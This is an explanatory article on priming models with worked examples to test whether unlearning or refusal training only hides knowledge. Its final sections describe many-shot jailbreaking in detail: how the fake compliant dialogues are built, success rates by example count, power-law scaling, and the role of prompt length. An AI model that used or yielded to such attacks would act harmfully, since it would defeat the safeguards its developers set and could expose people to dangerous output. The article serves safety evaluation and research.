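# Few-Shot and Many-Shot Prompting as a Test for Suppressed Knowledge in Language Models

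## What priming with examples tests, and four ways a score can rise

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until they encode much of what the writing contained. The developer may not want to share some of that knowledge with every user. Further training can make the model decline a subject or score badly on it, but a refusal or a bad score does not show whether the weights still encode the knowledge. One easy way to test this is to put worked examples, each a question with its answer, in the prompt before the real question and see whether the score recovers. This is called few-shot prompting when there are a handful of examples and many-shot prompting when there are dozens or hundreds. Priming is a broader term for placing any examples or related text before a question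 to see whether the answer improves.

The test takes minutes to run, but it is easy to misread because a score can rise for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge.

### How a model comes to withhold knowledge

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. In the usual recipe, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out, the developer takes ordinary pairs of prompts and good responses, mixes in some harmful prompts paired with refusals, and trains the model to imitate all of them. The training minimises

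$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the wanted response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word), and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token. For a harmful prompt the wanted response is a refusal, so training makes the refusal more likely. Nothing in the formula asks for the underlying facts to go. It also takes very little data: if about 5% of the pairs are refusals, that is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. This looks more like attaching a new response to a kind of prompt than like rewriting what the model absorbed in its original training.

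Unlearning is more ambitious than refusal training. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) define its goal as a system that no longer shows or retains the knowledge in a chosen set of texts but performs the same on everything else. Some methods run ordinary training in reverse on those texts, and others push the model's internal representation of the subject towards random noise. One variant trains the model to reply "I don't know", which amounts to refusal training. Barez and colleagues write that unlearning through adjustments like these tends to "mask rather than eliminate capabilities".

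*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why masking is so common. Nobody can find one fact in a model's weights and delete it like a row in a database. The sure way to keep particular data out of the weights is to train a new model without that data, which is often too expensive at current model sizes. Most unlearning of generative models therefore tries to make unwanted text less likely in the outputs.

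So a model may score low because it lacks the knowledge, or because the knowledge is suppressed, which means it is still in the weights but the model does not show it when asked normally. Someone who sees only the test result cannot tell which is true, and may be about to use that result to decide whether to release the model. If the knowledge is suppressed, the low score is what *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls a false negative, in which the evaluation misses a dangerous capability that the model has. The mistake is worst when the developer publishes the model's weights, since anyone can then modify the model and nobody can recall the copies.

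The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use testing methods that "minimize under-elicitation", according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Elicitation means drawing out abilities that a plain question would leave hidden. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which good elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more compute would have. Worked examples are among the simplest elicitation methods.

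### Shots and in-context learning

The vocabulary comes largely from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt gives only an instruction or a bare question. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, whose prompt could hold 2,048 tokens. The model's weights don't change, so any improvement comes from its use of the text in the prompt. This is called in-context learning. Later models accept far longer prompts, which made it possible to try hundreds of examples, including to get past refusal training.

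Suppose a developer has tried to make a model forget astronomy. A tester might send this two-shot prompt:

```
Which of these is a string instrument?
(A) flute   (B) cello   (C) trumpet   (D) drum
Answer: B

Which country has Lisbon as its capital?
(A) Portugal   (B) Spain   (C) Brazil   (D) Italy
Answer: A

Which planet does the moon Titan orbit?
(A) Mars   (B) Jupiter   (C) Saturn   (D) Neptune
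Answer:
```

The model continues the text, and the obvious continuation is a letter. The zero-shot version is the Titan question alone.

"Learning" may be the wrong word for what a model does with the examples in its prompt. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues say that their terms leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises a pattern from its training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, later named these possibilities task learning and task recognition. Both concern tasks, such as answering with one letter, whereas a test for suppressed knowledge concerns facts. Facts are harder to pick up from examples, because examples about cellos or Lisbon give no information about where Titan is.

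The tester asks the model a set of astronomy questions without examples, asks them again with examples, and compares the scores. The tester also compares both scores with the model's score before the developer tried to remove the subject and with the chance level, which is 25% with four options. Suppose the score climbs from near chance back towards its old level, and the examples did not contain the answers. This shows that the answers were in the weights all along only if nothing else could have raised the score.

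### Four explanations of a gain

Examples in the prompt can raise a model's score in four ways. The model may become willing or able to answer in the required form, recall stored knowledge, learn the answer from the prompt, or guess better. Only recall shows that the tested knowledge was suppressed.

**Answering in the required form.** Asked cold, a model may refuse, produce gibberish, or write a paragraph where the grader expects a letter, and the grader usually counts all of these as wrong. Worked examples show what an answer should look like. People need this help too, as Brown and colleagues point out: a request for "a table of world records for the 200m dash" leaves it unclear what the table should include. The effect on a score can be large. Write the score as

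$$s = r \times a$$

where $r$ is the share of questions the model answers and $a$ its accuracy on those. Say it refuses 80 questions out of 100 and guesses on the rest. It gets about 5 right, so $s = 0.20 \times 0.25 = 5\%$. If examples lead it to answer all 100, still by guessing, it gets about 25. The score has risen fivefold and the model may hold no astronomy at all. A climb from below chance to chance is therefore no evidence of knowledge.

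For this reason it helps to report $a$ next to $s$, as *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) does. But $a$ can mislead as well, because the questions a model answers without examples may be the easy ones, so it helps to look at the questions it answers only with examples. A model might answer 20 questions without examples and get 14 right, then answer all 100 with examples and get 44 right. Its accuracy on answered questions would drop from 70% to 44%. Yet if the original 14 are still right, the model got 30 of the 80 newly answered questions right, where guessing would give about 20, a difference of about two and a half standard deviations.

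In **recall**, the weights still hold the link between Titan and Saturn, but the later training stopped it from reaching the output under ordinary conditions. Doshi and Stickland describe this kind of unlearning as a filter that makes the model refuse. Examples change the conditions, and the model gives the answer. Recall will often occur together with restored answering, since a model that refuses cannot show what it has stored. The two differ in whether the new answers are right more often than guesses would be.

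**Learning from the prompt.** A model can copy an answer from the prompt or work one out from the information there. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that has lost the concept of a tiger but still has the concepts of cats, bigness and stripes. If a user defines a tiger as a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. The definition would work just as well on a model that never had the concept, so success after such a prompt doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge. Even a slight hint can help. An example mentioning that many of Saturn's moons are named after the Titans of Greek myth would make the question about Titan much easier to answer.

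**Better guessing.** A model can sometimes guess the answer to a multiple-choice question without knowing the tested fact. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of a soda can listed with Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A test-taker who never sees the question can pick the can as the odd one out. They are less worried about a test-taker who infers that the question must be about recycling, since that takes some actual knowledge. On the biology part of WMDP, a public benchmark that uses proxy questions for hazardous knowledge, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, almost twice the 25% expected by chance. Examples could strengthen such habits if their correct options happen to be long and the model copies the pattern. Leftover knowledge also helps. A model that can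 rule out Mars has a one-in-three chance of guessing Titan's planet, so the expected score for a model without the tested fact may be some way above 25%.

### Three kinds of priming material

What a tester puts before the question decides which of these explanations survive.

| Material | For the Titan question | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated examples | Answered questions on music and capital cities | Learning the fact from the prompt |
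| Same-domain examples | Answered questions on comets and eclipses | Copying the answer, but not working it out |
| Answer-bearing context | A paragraph that says Titan orbits Saturn | None of the four |

Examples unrelated to the tested facts give the clearest test of recall. Doshi and Stickland used five answered questions from a single school or professional subject to "encourage the model to answer". Such examples can restore the answer format and may improve the model's guesses, but they cannot teach it those facts. If the score rises well beyond what guessing would give, recall is the likely explanation.

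Same-domain examples make the result somewhat less clear, but they are plausibly more likely to bring back forgotten material than a question about cellos is. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, supplied general context about a subject in the hope of "resurfacing existing suppressed knowledge that was not provided". Such examples are also more likely to give something away, so the tester has to check them for hints as well as answers.

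When the context contains the answer, a rise in score doesn't show whether the weights hold the knowledge, because the model can read the answer from the context. O'Brien and colleagues call this an open-book test, as opposed to a closed-book one. It is useful when the score does not rise. A model that still fails with the answer in front of it has a problem other than missing knowledge. It may be refusing, or the earlier training may have damaged its ability to use text on that subject.

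None of the three deals with guessing. To account for it, a tester can discard questions that models can answer from the options alone, or give the same prompts to a never-trained control, a comparable model that never saw the material. Any gain in the control's score cannot come from recall. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained from scratch without the concept as the ideal reference, but calls it prohibitively expensive. That is too pessimistic for small models, because O'Brien and colleagues had already built several with 6.9 billion weights. Peleg and colleagues instead use questions about invented authors, who cannot have appeared in any model's original training. Such questions would also suit tests of priming. If examples raise the score on invented authors too, that part of the gain is not recall.

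### Why testers use it, and how to read the result

Priming needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send prompts and read replies. Outside evaluators often get nothing more, and only for days. Charnock and colleagues report that two such evaluators, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fine-tuning recovery, the usual comparison, restores a lost score by training the model further, which requires the weights or permission to train. Priming also resembles what an ordinary user could do, so a successful prompt shows a weakness in the safeguard as well as something about the weights.

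A rise in score on one well-controlled set of prompts can establish that the weights held at least some of the tested answers, but not that all the knowledge survived. If the score doesn't rise, the knowledge may still be there, because a few sets of examples can't rule out recovery by other prompts or methods. The suppression may respond to the question itself, whatever precedes it. The examples may be too few or badly chosen, or the model may have become worse at using examples of any kind. Fine-tuning might still bring the answers back within a few steps. To argue that the knowledge is gone, a tester needs further evidence, such as the model relearning the subject no faster than a control model that was never trained on it.

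## Experiments that separate recognising a task from learning it

How far a tester can trust a recovered score depends on how much the model can learn from the examples themselves. Pan and colleagues measured this in 2023 on models with nothing suppressed. They split in-context learning into task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a familiar task, then does it using knowledge already in its weights. In task learning, the model uses the examples to work out a new rule for getting from inputs to outputs.

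A model that only recognises tasks takes no notice of which label goes with which input:

$$\Pr\big(\hat{y} \,\big|\, q,\ (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_K,y_K)\big) = \Pr\big(\hat{y} \,\big|\, q,\ [x_1,\dots,x_K],\ [y_1,\dots,y_K]\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and label of example $i$ out of $K$, and $q$ is the input the model must label. The model is as likely to predict $\hat{y}$ from the input-label pairs (left) as from the inputs and labels given separately (right). If shuffling the labels changes the prediction, the model is using the pairing.

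### Three versions of one prompt

Suppose the task is to sort film reviews, and two labelled reviews come before the test review "I laughed all the way through".

| Condition | "A joy from start to finish" | "Two hours I want back" | Right answer for the test review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | positive | negative | positive |
| Random labels | negative | negative | positive |
| Symbols | 1 | 0 | 1 |

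With correct labels, recognition and learning can both help, so the score doesn't separate them.

In the random-label condition, Pan and colleagues assigned each example's label at random, so the pairs carry no information about the rule. The prompt still contains film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", which are enough to suggest that the task is sentiment classification. A score above chance therefore has to come from recognising the task.

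The researchers replaced the descriptive labels with symbols and removed phrases such as "The sentiment is", so the model could learn that 1 goes with praise only by comparing the example pairs. Even digits carried associations (the models linked "0" with negative), so the researchers drew a new assignment of symbols to labels for every test prompt.

The symbol condition still depends on some stored knowledge, because the model needs its existing ability to recognise praise and only the link from praise to 1 is new. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern back to concepts from its original training.

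### Learning improved with scale and recognition did not

They ran the three conditions on 16 classification datasets, covering sentiment, toxicity, topic, stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. The models were GPT-3 in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion weights, Meta's OPT in six sizes from 350 million to 66 billion, and Meta's LLaMA in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion. Each prompt contained 8, 16 or 32 examples.

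Even the smallest models recognised tasks to some extent. With eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 beat random guessing by about 10 percentage points and the smallest OPT by about 5. Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer.

Learning a task depended on model size. With symbols as labels, small models did about equally badly however many examples they got, while the largest improved steeply with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct labels. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but still scored lower with symbols than with correct labels. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

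Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that random labels barely hurt performance, which suggested that models don't learn from labels at all. Pan and colleagues' results explain this finding. Most of the 2022 experiments used models of at most 13 billion weights and 16 examples, and Pan and colleagues also found only a small gap with small models and few examples.

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) got a similar result in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* by flipping the labels, so that praise was labelled negative. Small models ignored the flip and answered from their training, while large ones could follow it. Further training to follow instructions strengthened models' ability to learn a mapping, but it strengthened their reliance on prior associations more. Most models that a tester would examine for suppressed knowledge have had such training.

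*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same three conditions to snapshots saved during models' original training. From one snapshot to the next, task recognition often improved while task learning got worse, or the reverse. Models with stronger trade-offs tended to end up worse at using correctly labelled examples, with a correlation of −0.59.

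The flat recognition curve is somewhat suspect because random labels may do more than prevent learning. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to estimate quantities such as the price of a used car. When they replaced the prices in the examples with random numbers, the estimates got worse, and they were worse with 100 such examples than with 10. The models were apparently learning from the random numbers. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), shuffled labels lowered the score of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, below its score with no examples, and the drop was greater for the larger versions.

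A model's score with random labels may reflect how well it recognises the task, minus the harm from learning the random labels. If both grow with scale, the score can stay flat while recognition improves. Pan and colleagues' evidence that even small models recognise tasks is therefore much stronger than their evidence that recognition doesn't improve with scale. Testers should use examples with correct answers, since wrong ones can lower the model's score below what it could otherwise reach.

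### The parts of the model that do each job

All of this evidence comes from changing prompts and measuring scores. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, instead looked for task recognition and task learning inside six models with 3 billion to 34 billion weights. They examined attention heads, small components that each carry information from earlier parts of the text to the current position. Their main model, Llama 3 8B, has 1,024 of these heads.

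A head's output is a list of numbers, $a$, which makes some next words more likely and others less. Each possible label $y$ also has its own list of numbers, $w_y$, and the product $a^\top w_y$ is how much the head directly raises the model's score for that label. Yang and colleagues gave every head two ratings:

$$R = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad L = \frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } a^\top (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

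$P$ keeps only the part of the output that concerns the task's labels, and $y^*$ is the correct label. A head with a high $R$ pushes the model towards the labels as a group, both "positive" and "negative", while a head with a high $L$ favours the correct label over the others.

They then disabled the top 3% of heads of each kind and tested Llama 3 8B on seven classification datasets with eight examples per prompt. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the learning heads, accuracy dropped by about 30%, but the share of valid labels dropped by only about 10%. The model still answered "positive" or "negative", but chose the wrong one much more often.

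In the formula $s = r \times a$ from the previous section, $r$ is the share of answers that are valid labels and $a$ is the accuracy on those answers. Disabling recognition heads mostly lowers $r$, and disabling learning heads mostly lowers $a$.

Yang and colleagues also tested the split by altering the prompts. Scrambling the letters of the example texts left no usable rule to learn, and disabling the learning heads then made almost no difference. When they flipped the labels instead, disabling those heads raised accuracy, presumably because the model stopped following the false rule.

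They also restored recognition by recording what the recognition heads produced on prompts with examples, averaging it, and adding it to the model's internal state on prompts without examples. On Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy to about the level that real examples gave. Much of the benefit of examples for an ordinary model on these tasks therefore comes from getting it to answer with one of the task's labels.

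Their names for the heads are easy to misread, though. "Recognition" here means finding the set of allowed labels, which is narrower than what Pan and colleagues meant, and "learning" covers any preference for the correct label, whether it comes from the prompt or the weights. In one experiment the prompts paired countries with capitals and adjectives with their opposites, as in "France, big → Paris, small", and ended with "Germany, quick →". The heads that favoured Berlin over other capitals counted as learning heads. But if the examples are about other countries, Berlin can only come from the weights, so activity in a learning head doesn't prove that the model got its answer from the prompt.

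In 2026, *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* added evidence that a model can recognise a task even when the example labels are wrong. When the researchers replaced the labels with random unrelated words, the part of the model's internal state that represented the relation between inputs and outputs changed less than the state as a whole.

### Why examples can teach a rule but not an isolated fact

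Sixteen labelled reviews can teach a model that 1 means praise because each is evidence about the same rule. Facts often don't share a rule that a model could learn from examples. For instance, a model can't work out when Richard Feynman was born from the fact that Albert Einstein was born in 1879.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) has a precise definition of such arbitrary facts. For each question $c$ there is a set of possible answers $\mathcal{R}_c$, and chance picks the correct one, $a_c$, with equal probability for each and independently of every other question. It follows that for any number $k$ of other questions with their answers,

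$$P\big(a_c = r \mid a_{c_1}, \dots, a_{c_k}\big) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}_c|}$$

A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, whether the prompt contains five other people's birthdays or five hundred. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such facts from general rules in a theory of what models must store. However well a model learns the rules, facts that don't follow from them still take up memory.

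Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, came close to testing this directly. They gave the model Mistral-7B a list of 200 Nobel laureates with their birth years, with no question or instruction, and recorded the probability it gave to each correct year. The average probability rose along the list and levelled off at about 0.85. They then replaced 40 of the laureates with invented people and years. The model gave those years probabilities close to zero, even after many other name–year pairs, while the probabilities for the surrounding laureates hardly changed. The list was enough to show that the task was to produce birth years, but it did not enable the model to produce years missing from its weights.

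When the researchers instead gave 40 real laureates wrong years, the probabilities for their neighbours fell sharply. Wu and colleagues call the examples' effect "task learning" because correct pairs matter, but the model is still recalling the year from its weights, using the examples to identify the question.

The number of examples a model needs to recognise a task seems to depend on how clear the question is. Wu and colleagues settled on 50, but Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, found that a single example worked better than a written instruction and that more examples added little. Their result is an average over tasks about sentiment, capital cities and the colours of objects. "France, Paris" is probably easier to interpret than a name followed by a year, which could be the year of birth, death or a prize. Under one account of refusal training, discussed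 later, recognition can also take many examples.

Some real facts can be guessed from patterns in other facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tried to predict facts in a standard test set from other facts of the same kind, using simple statistics and no language model. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact scored 17.3%. Matching words in a name to likely answers scored 24.6% overall and 62% for manufacturers, because a product's name can contain the answer, as in Chevrolet Impala. For capital cities, where each answer belongs to one country, the two methods scored only 0.2% and 0.3%. Prompts that the researchers tuned on such facts drew some correct answers even from an untrained network with random weights.

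Same-domain examples can leak regularities of this kind. Unrelated examples avoid that, but they may work poorly as prompts. In the 2026 experiments on images, colour-naming examples raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on a counting task by 2.5 points, but examples from the other non-counting tasks lowered it. If unrelated examples fail to raise a score, the mismatch between tasks may be part of the reason.

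Examples that leave out the tested answers can still teach a model a skill. Suppose a developer has tried to remove a model's ability to sort reviews, and 32 labelled reviews bring it back. The model may have kept the skill or relearned it from the examples, and the score would be the same either way. Isolated facts are better test targets for this reason. However, many real questions require both facts and skills, such as a chemistry problem that needs a boiling point and a method of calculation. Related facts can also sometimes let a model derive a concept it has lost.

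### Applying this to a model with something suppressed

Pan and colleagues tested only classification. They left out multiple-choice datasets because it was hard to replace the answers with symbols, yet the usual benchmarks for hazardous knowledge are multiple choice. They also stopped at 32 examples, whereas later work on refusal training found that gains continued over hundreds. Since none of their models had been through unlearning, a tester cannot infer from a flat recognition curve how many examples it takes to get past a trained refusal, or whether any number would.

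A model can also fail to produce facts it has stored even when nobody has tried to suppress them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the source text up to the point where the answer appears. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not reliably answer differently worded questions about 25–33% of them.

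Examples might bring out knowledge that was already hard to reach before unlearning, and a tester could mistake it for knowledge that unlearning had hidden. Giving the same examples to the original model helps to tell the two apart. If the original model's score rises just as much, the unlearned model's gain is weak evidence that the examples undid the unlearning, even if the answers came from its weights.

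## Hundreds of examples against refusal training

Pan and colleagues used at most 32 examples. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used up to 256, on models that developers had trained to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it not to do. Earlier researchers had tried jailbreaking models with a few examples. Using hundreds became practical during 2023, when the maximum prompt length grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million.

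The prompt is an invented conversation in which an assistant answers many questions the real model would refuse, and it ends with the question the tester wants answered. Anil and colleagues had a model without refusal training write the examples. They sent each conversation as a single message through a programming interface, because apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert invented assistant replies.

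### Models, tasks and measures

The study tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B, with most of the experiments on Claude 2.0. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the scores are out of date, but later work still uses the study's design and mathematics.

The first of three question sets contained malicious requests for help with violence or hatred, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The second contained yes-or-no personality questions that tested for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third contained 568 harmless questions, on subjects such as Cantonese opera, and the unwanted behaviour was insulting the person asking.

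Only the malicious requests could bring out suppressed knowledge. A model doesn't need hidden facts to express a psychopathic opinion or insult someone, so success on those sets shows only that examples can override trained behaviour.

The researchers measured success in two ways. One was to generate responses and count how many a classifier marked as harmful rather than as refusals. The classifier was Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about 12 labelled examples. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses.

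The other measure was negative log-likelihood. The researchers took a harmful answer they already had and calculated how likely the model was to produce it:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \dots, q_n, a_n, q^*)\big]$$

Here $q_1, a_1$ to $q_n, a_n$ are the $n$ example questions and answers, $q^*$ is the final question, and $a^*$ is the harmful answer to it. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many such prompts. If the model gives $a^*$ a probability of 1%, the negative log-likelihood is 4.6, and at 50% it is 0.69.

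Negative log-likelihood can reveal changes that don't show up in generated responses. If examples raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, its negative log-likelihood falls from 13.8 to 6.9, but a tester who generates 100 responses will probably see only refusals in both cases.

The likelihood measure is harder to interpret for long answers, though. It applies to one exact text, and the researchers added up the values for all the text's tokens, which gave totals in the hundreds. That text can become more likely because the model has picked up the style of the examples, even if the model is no more willing to answer.

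### Success by number of examples

The share of malicious requests that got a harmful response from Claude 2.0 rose as follows:

| Examples | Violence or hatred | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
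| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues report that the attack didn't work at all with five examples and worked consistently with 256. They saw no plateau in prompts of up to about 70,000 tokens. "Consistently" is too strong for violence and hatred, where the model still refused more than half of the requests at 205 examples. Values below about 2% mean little, because the classifier's error rate was also about 2%.

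*Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's public summary, describes harmful responses as becoming more likely once the number of examples passes a certain point. The table shows a similar pattern, since harmful responses barely increase before 16 examples. But negative log-likelihood was already falling over that range, so the apparent threshold comes partly from measuring the effect by counting responses.

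The other tasks needed fewer examples. On the personality questions, all five models gave the unwanted answer almost every time with about 128 examples. Claude 2.0 insulted people in half of its responses after about eight examples, though it took 256 to pass 90%. These tasks are close to what Pan and colleagues called task learning, because the examples directly show what kind of answer to give.

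A separate group within the team repeated the test with its own code on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Many-shot prompts succeeded more often against Claude 2.0 than any other jailbreak in the benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin.

The rows for four and eight examples matter as much as the last one in testing for suppressed knowledge, because a tester who stopped at eight examples would have concluded that examples make no difference to Claude 2.0.

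### The power law

On every task in the study, the negative log-likelihood followed the same kind of curve:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

- $C$ sets the height of the curve. With one example, the negative log-likelihood is $C + K$, so a large $C$ means that the model starts out very unlikely to give the harmful answer.
- $\alpha$, the exponent, sets how fast further examples help. If it were zero, they wouldn't help at all.
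- $K$ is the level that the curve approaches with unlimited examples. For a yes-or-no answer it can be close to zero. For a paragraph it can't be, because even a completely willing model could word the paragraph in countless ways.

When $K$ is zero, taking logarithms gives $\log \text{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n$. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with intercept $\log C$ and slope $-\alpha$, so researchers call $C$ the intercept.

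The formula gives the number of examples needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a chosen level $L$:

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Doubling $C$ therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by $2^{1/\alpha}$. That is a factor of 4 if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a factor of 16 if $\alpha$ is 0.25. With invented values for a single yes-or-no question, the probability of the harmful answer would be:

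| Examples | $C=4$, $\alpha=0.5$ | $C=8$, $\alpha=0.5$ | $C=4$, $\alpha=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 14% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 24% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% |

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, doubling $C$ raises the number of examples needed for a 37% chance from 16 to 64. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, doubling $C$ raises it from 256 to 4,096. Raising $C$ therefore makes the required prompt longer, especially when $\alpha$ is small, but a long enough prompt will still work as long as $\alpha$ is above zero and $K$ is low.

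The formula breaks down for a prompt with no examples, where $n^{-\alpha}$ is infinite. Anil and colleagues suggest a version that stays finite:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

The extra constant $n_c$ sets roughly how many examples are needed before the power law appears. This version fit the personality results for an older family of models well, even with few examples, though the researchers note that an extra constant makes any curve easier to fit.

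The law also holds for harmless tasks. Anthropic's base model for Claude 2.0, before any chat or refusal training, followed power laws on six ordinary benchmarks, including trivia and common-sense questions. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, it may be hard to block the jailbreak without weakening in-context learning.

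Anil and colleagues also show how a power law could arise. In their simplified model, one attention head averages a signal from every example and passes the result on. The signals differ slightly, and the variance of their average over $n$ examples is proportional to $1/n$. The gap between the chance of success and its limit is then also proportional to $1/n$, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because the exponents they measured varied with model size. The next section covers a different account, in which the model updates on the examples by Bayes' rule.

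### Refusal training raised the intercept and left the exponent alone

The researchers tracked the curve while models went through the usual safety training. This consisted of supervised training, where the model imitates chosen responses, and reinforcement learning, where a scoring system rewards good responses. Both raised $C$, making the model less likely to respond harmfully to a question asked without examples, but neither reduced $\alpha$, so extra examples remained proportionally as effective as before.

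They then trained models against the attack. The training data paired many-shot prompts of up to ten examples with harmless responses, and they tested the models on prompts with up to 30 examples. Again $C$ rose and $\alpha$ hardly moved. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of prompts gave the same outcome, with no significant change in $K$ either.

Reinforcement learning can also change how strongly a model concentrates probability on its most likely answers, which alone would shift negative log-likelihood. The researchers corrected for this by adjusting temperature, the setting that controls this concentration, and found that the change in concentration explained only a small part of the rise.

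If refusal training had erased knowledge, many examples of compliance should not have been enough to bring back harmful answers at an undiminished rate. The result is consistent with refusal being a response that training adds on top of what the model already has. This evidence is indirect, however, because negative log-likelihood measures the probability of a chosen text, not whether the text is true.

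Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they tended to need fewer examples to reach the same probability. Anil and colleagues worried that this would make future models more vulnerable. On two ordinary benchmarks, however, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics, a single exponent fit models of every size well.

### Examples from other subjects

A tester who doesn't have a piece of forbidden information can't write correct examples of it. Anil and colleagues therefore checked whether examples from other subjects would work. They always asked about deception in the final question, and the examples before it were either all about discrimination or drawn from every category except deception.

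The examples about discrimination failed, but the mixed examples worked as well as examples about deception. When the researchers repeated the test with each category as the target, mixed examples from other categories were less effective than matching ones in most cases, but success still rose steadily as they added more.

This is the closest the study comes to testing recall. Examples about weapons or prejudice contain no instructions for deceiving people, so the substance of the model's answers must have come from its weights. The failure of the narrow set also suggests that the model uses the examples to infer which questions the assistant will answer. When every example is about discrimination, it may infer only that the assistant answers questions on that topic, whereas examples from several categories may suggest that the assistant answers anything.

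However, deception is a poor subject for a test of factual knowledge. Writing a fake review takes writing skill but very little factual knowledge. The classifier also counted an answer as a success whether or not its advice would have worked.

### Whether the examples matter or only the length

Adding examples also makes the prompt longer, so Anil and colleagues increased both the number of examples and the prompt length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the two effects by filling the same 128,000 tokens with about 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. They tested versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 on 50 harmful requests that the models had refused when asked directly. Success depended mainly on prompt length and much less on the number of examples.

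They then changed what the prompts contained. On the Llama models, ordinary questions with harmless answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. Continuous prose and meaningless placeholder text also worked. Examples from mixed topics had no consistent advantage over examples from one topic, which conflicts with the earlier finding on diversity.

However, Kim and colleagues began the prompts in these comparisons with an instruction that itself encouraged unsafe answers. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The experiments therefore show that long prompts make another jailbreak more likely to succeed, but not that filler works as a jailbreak on its own.

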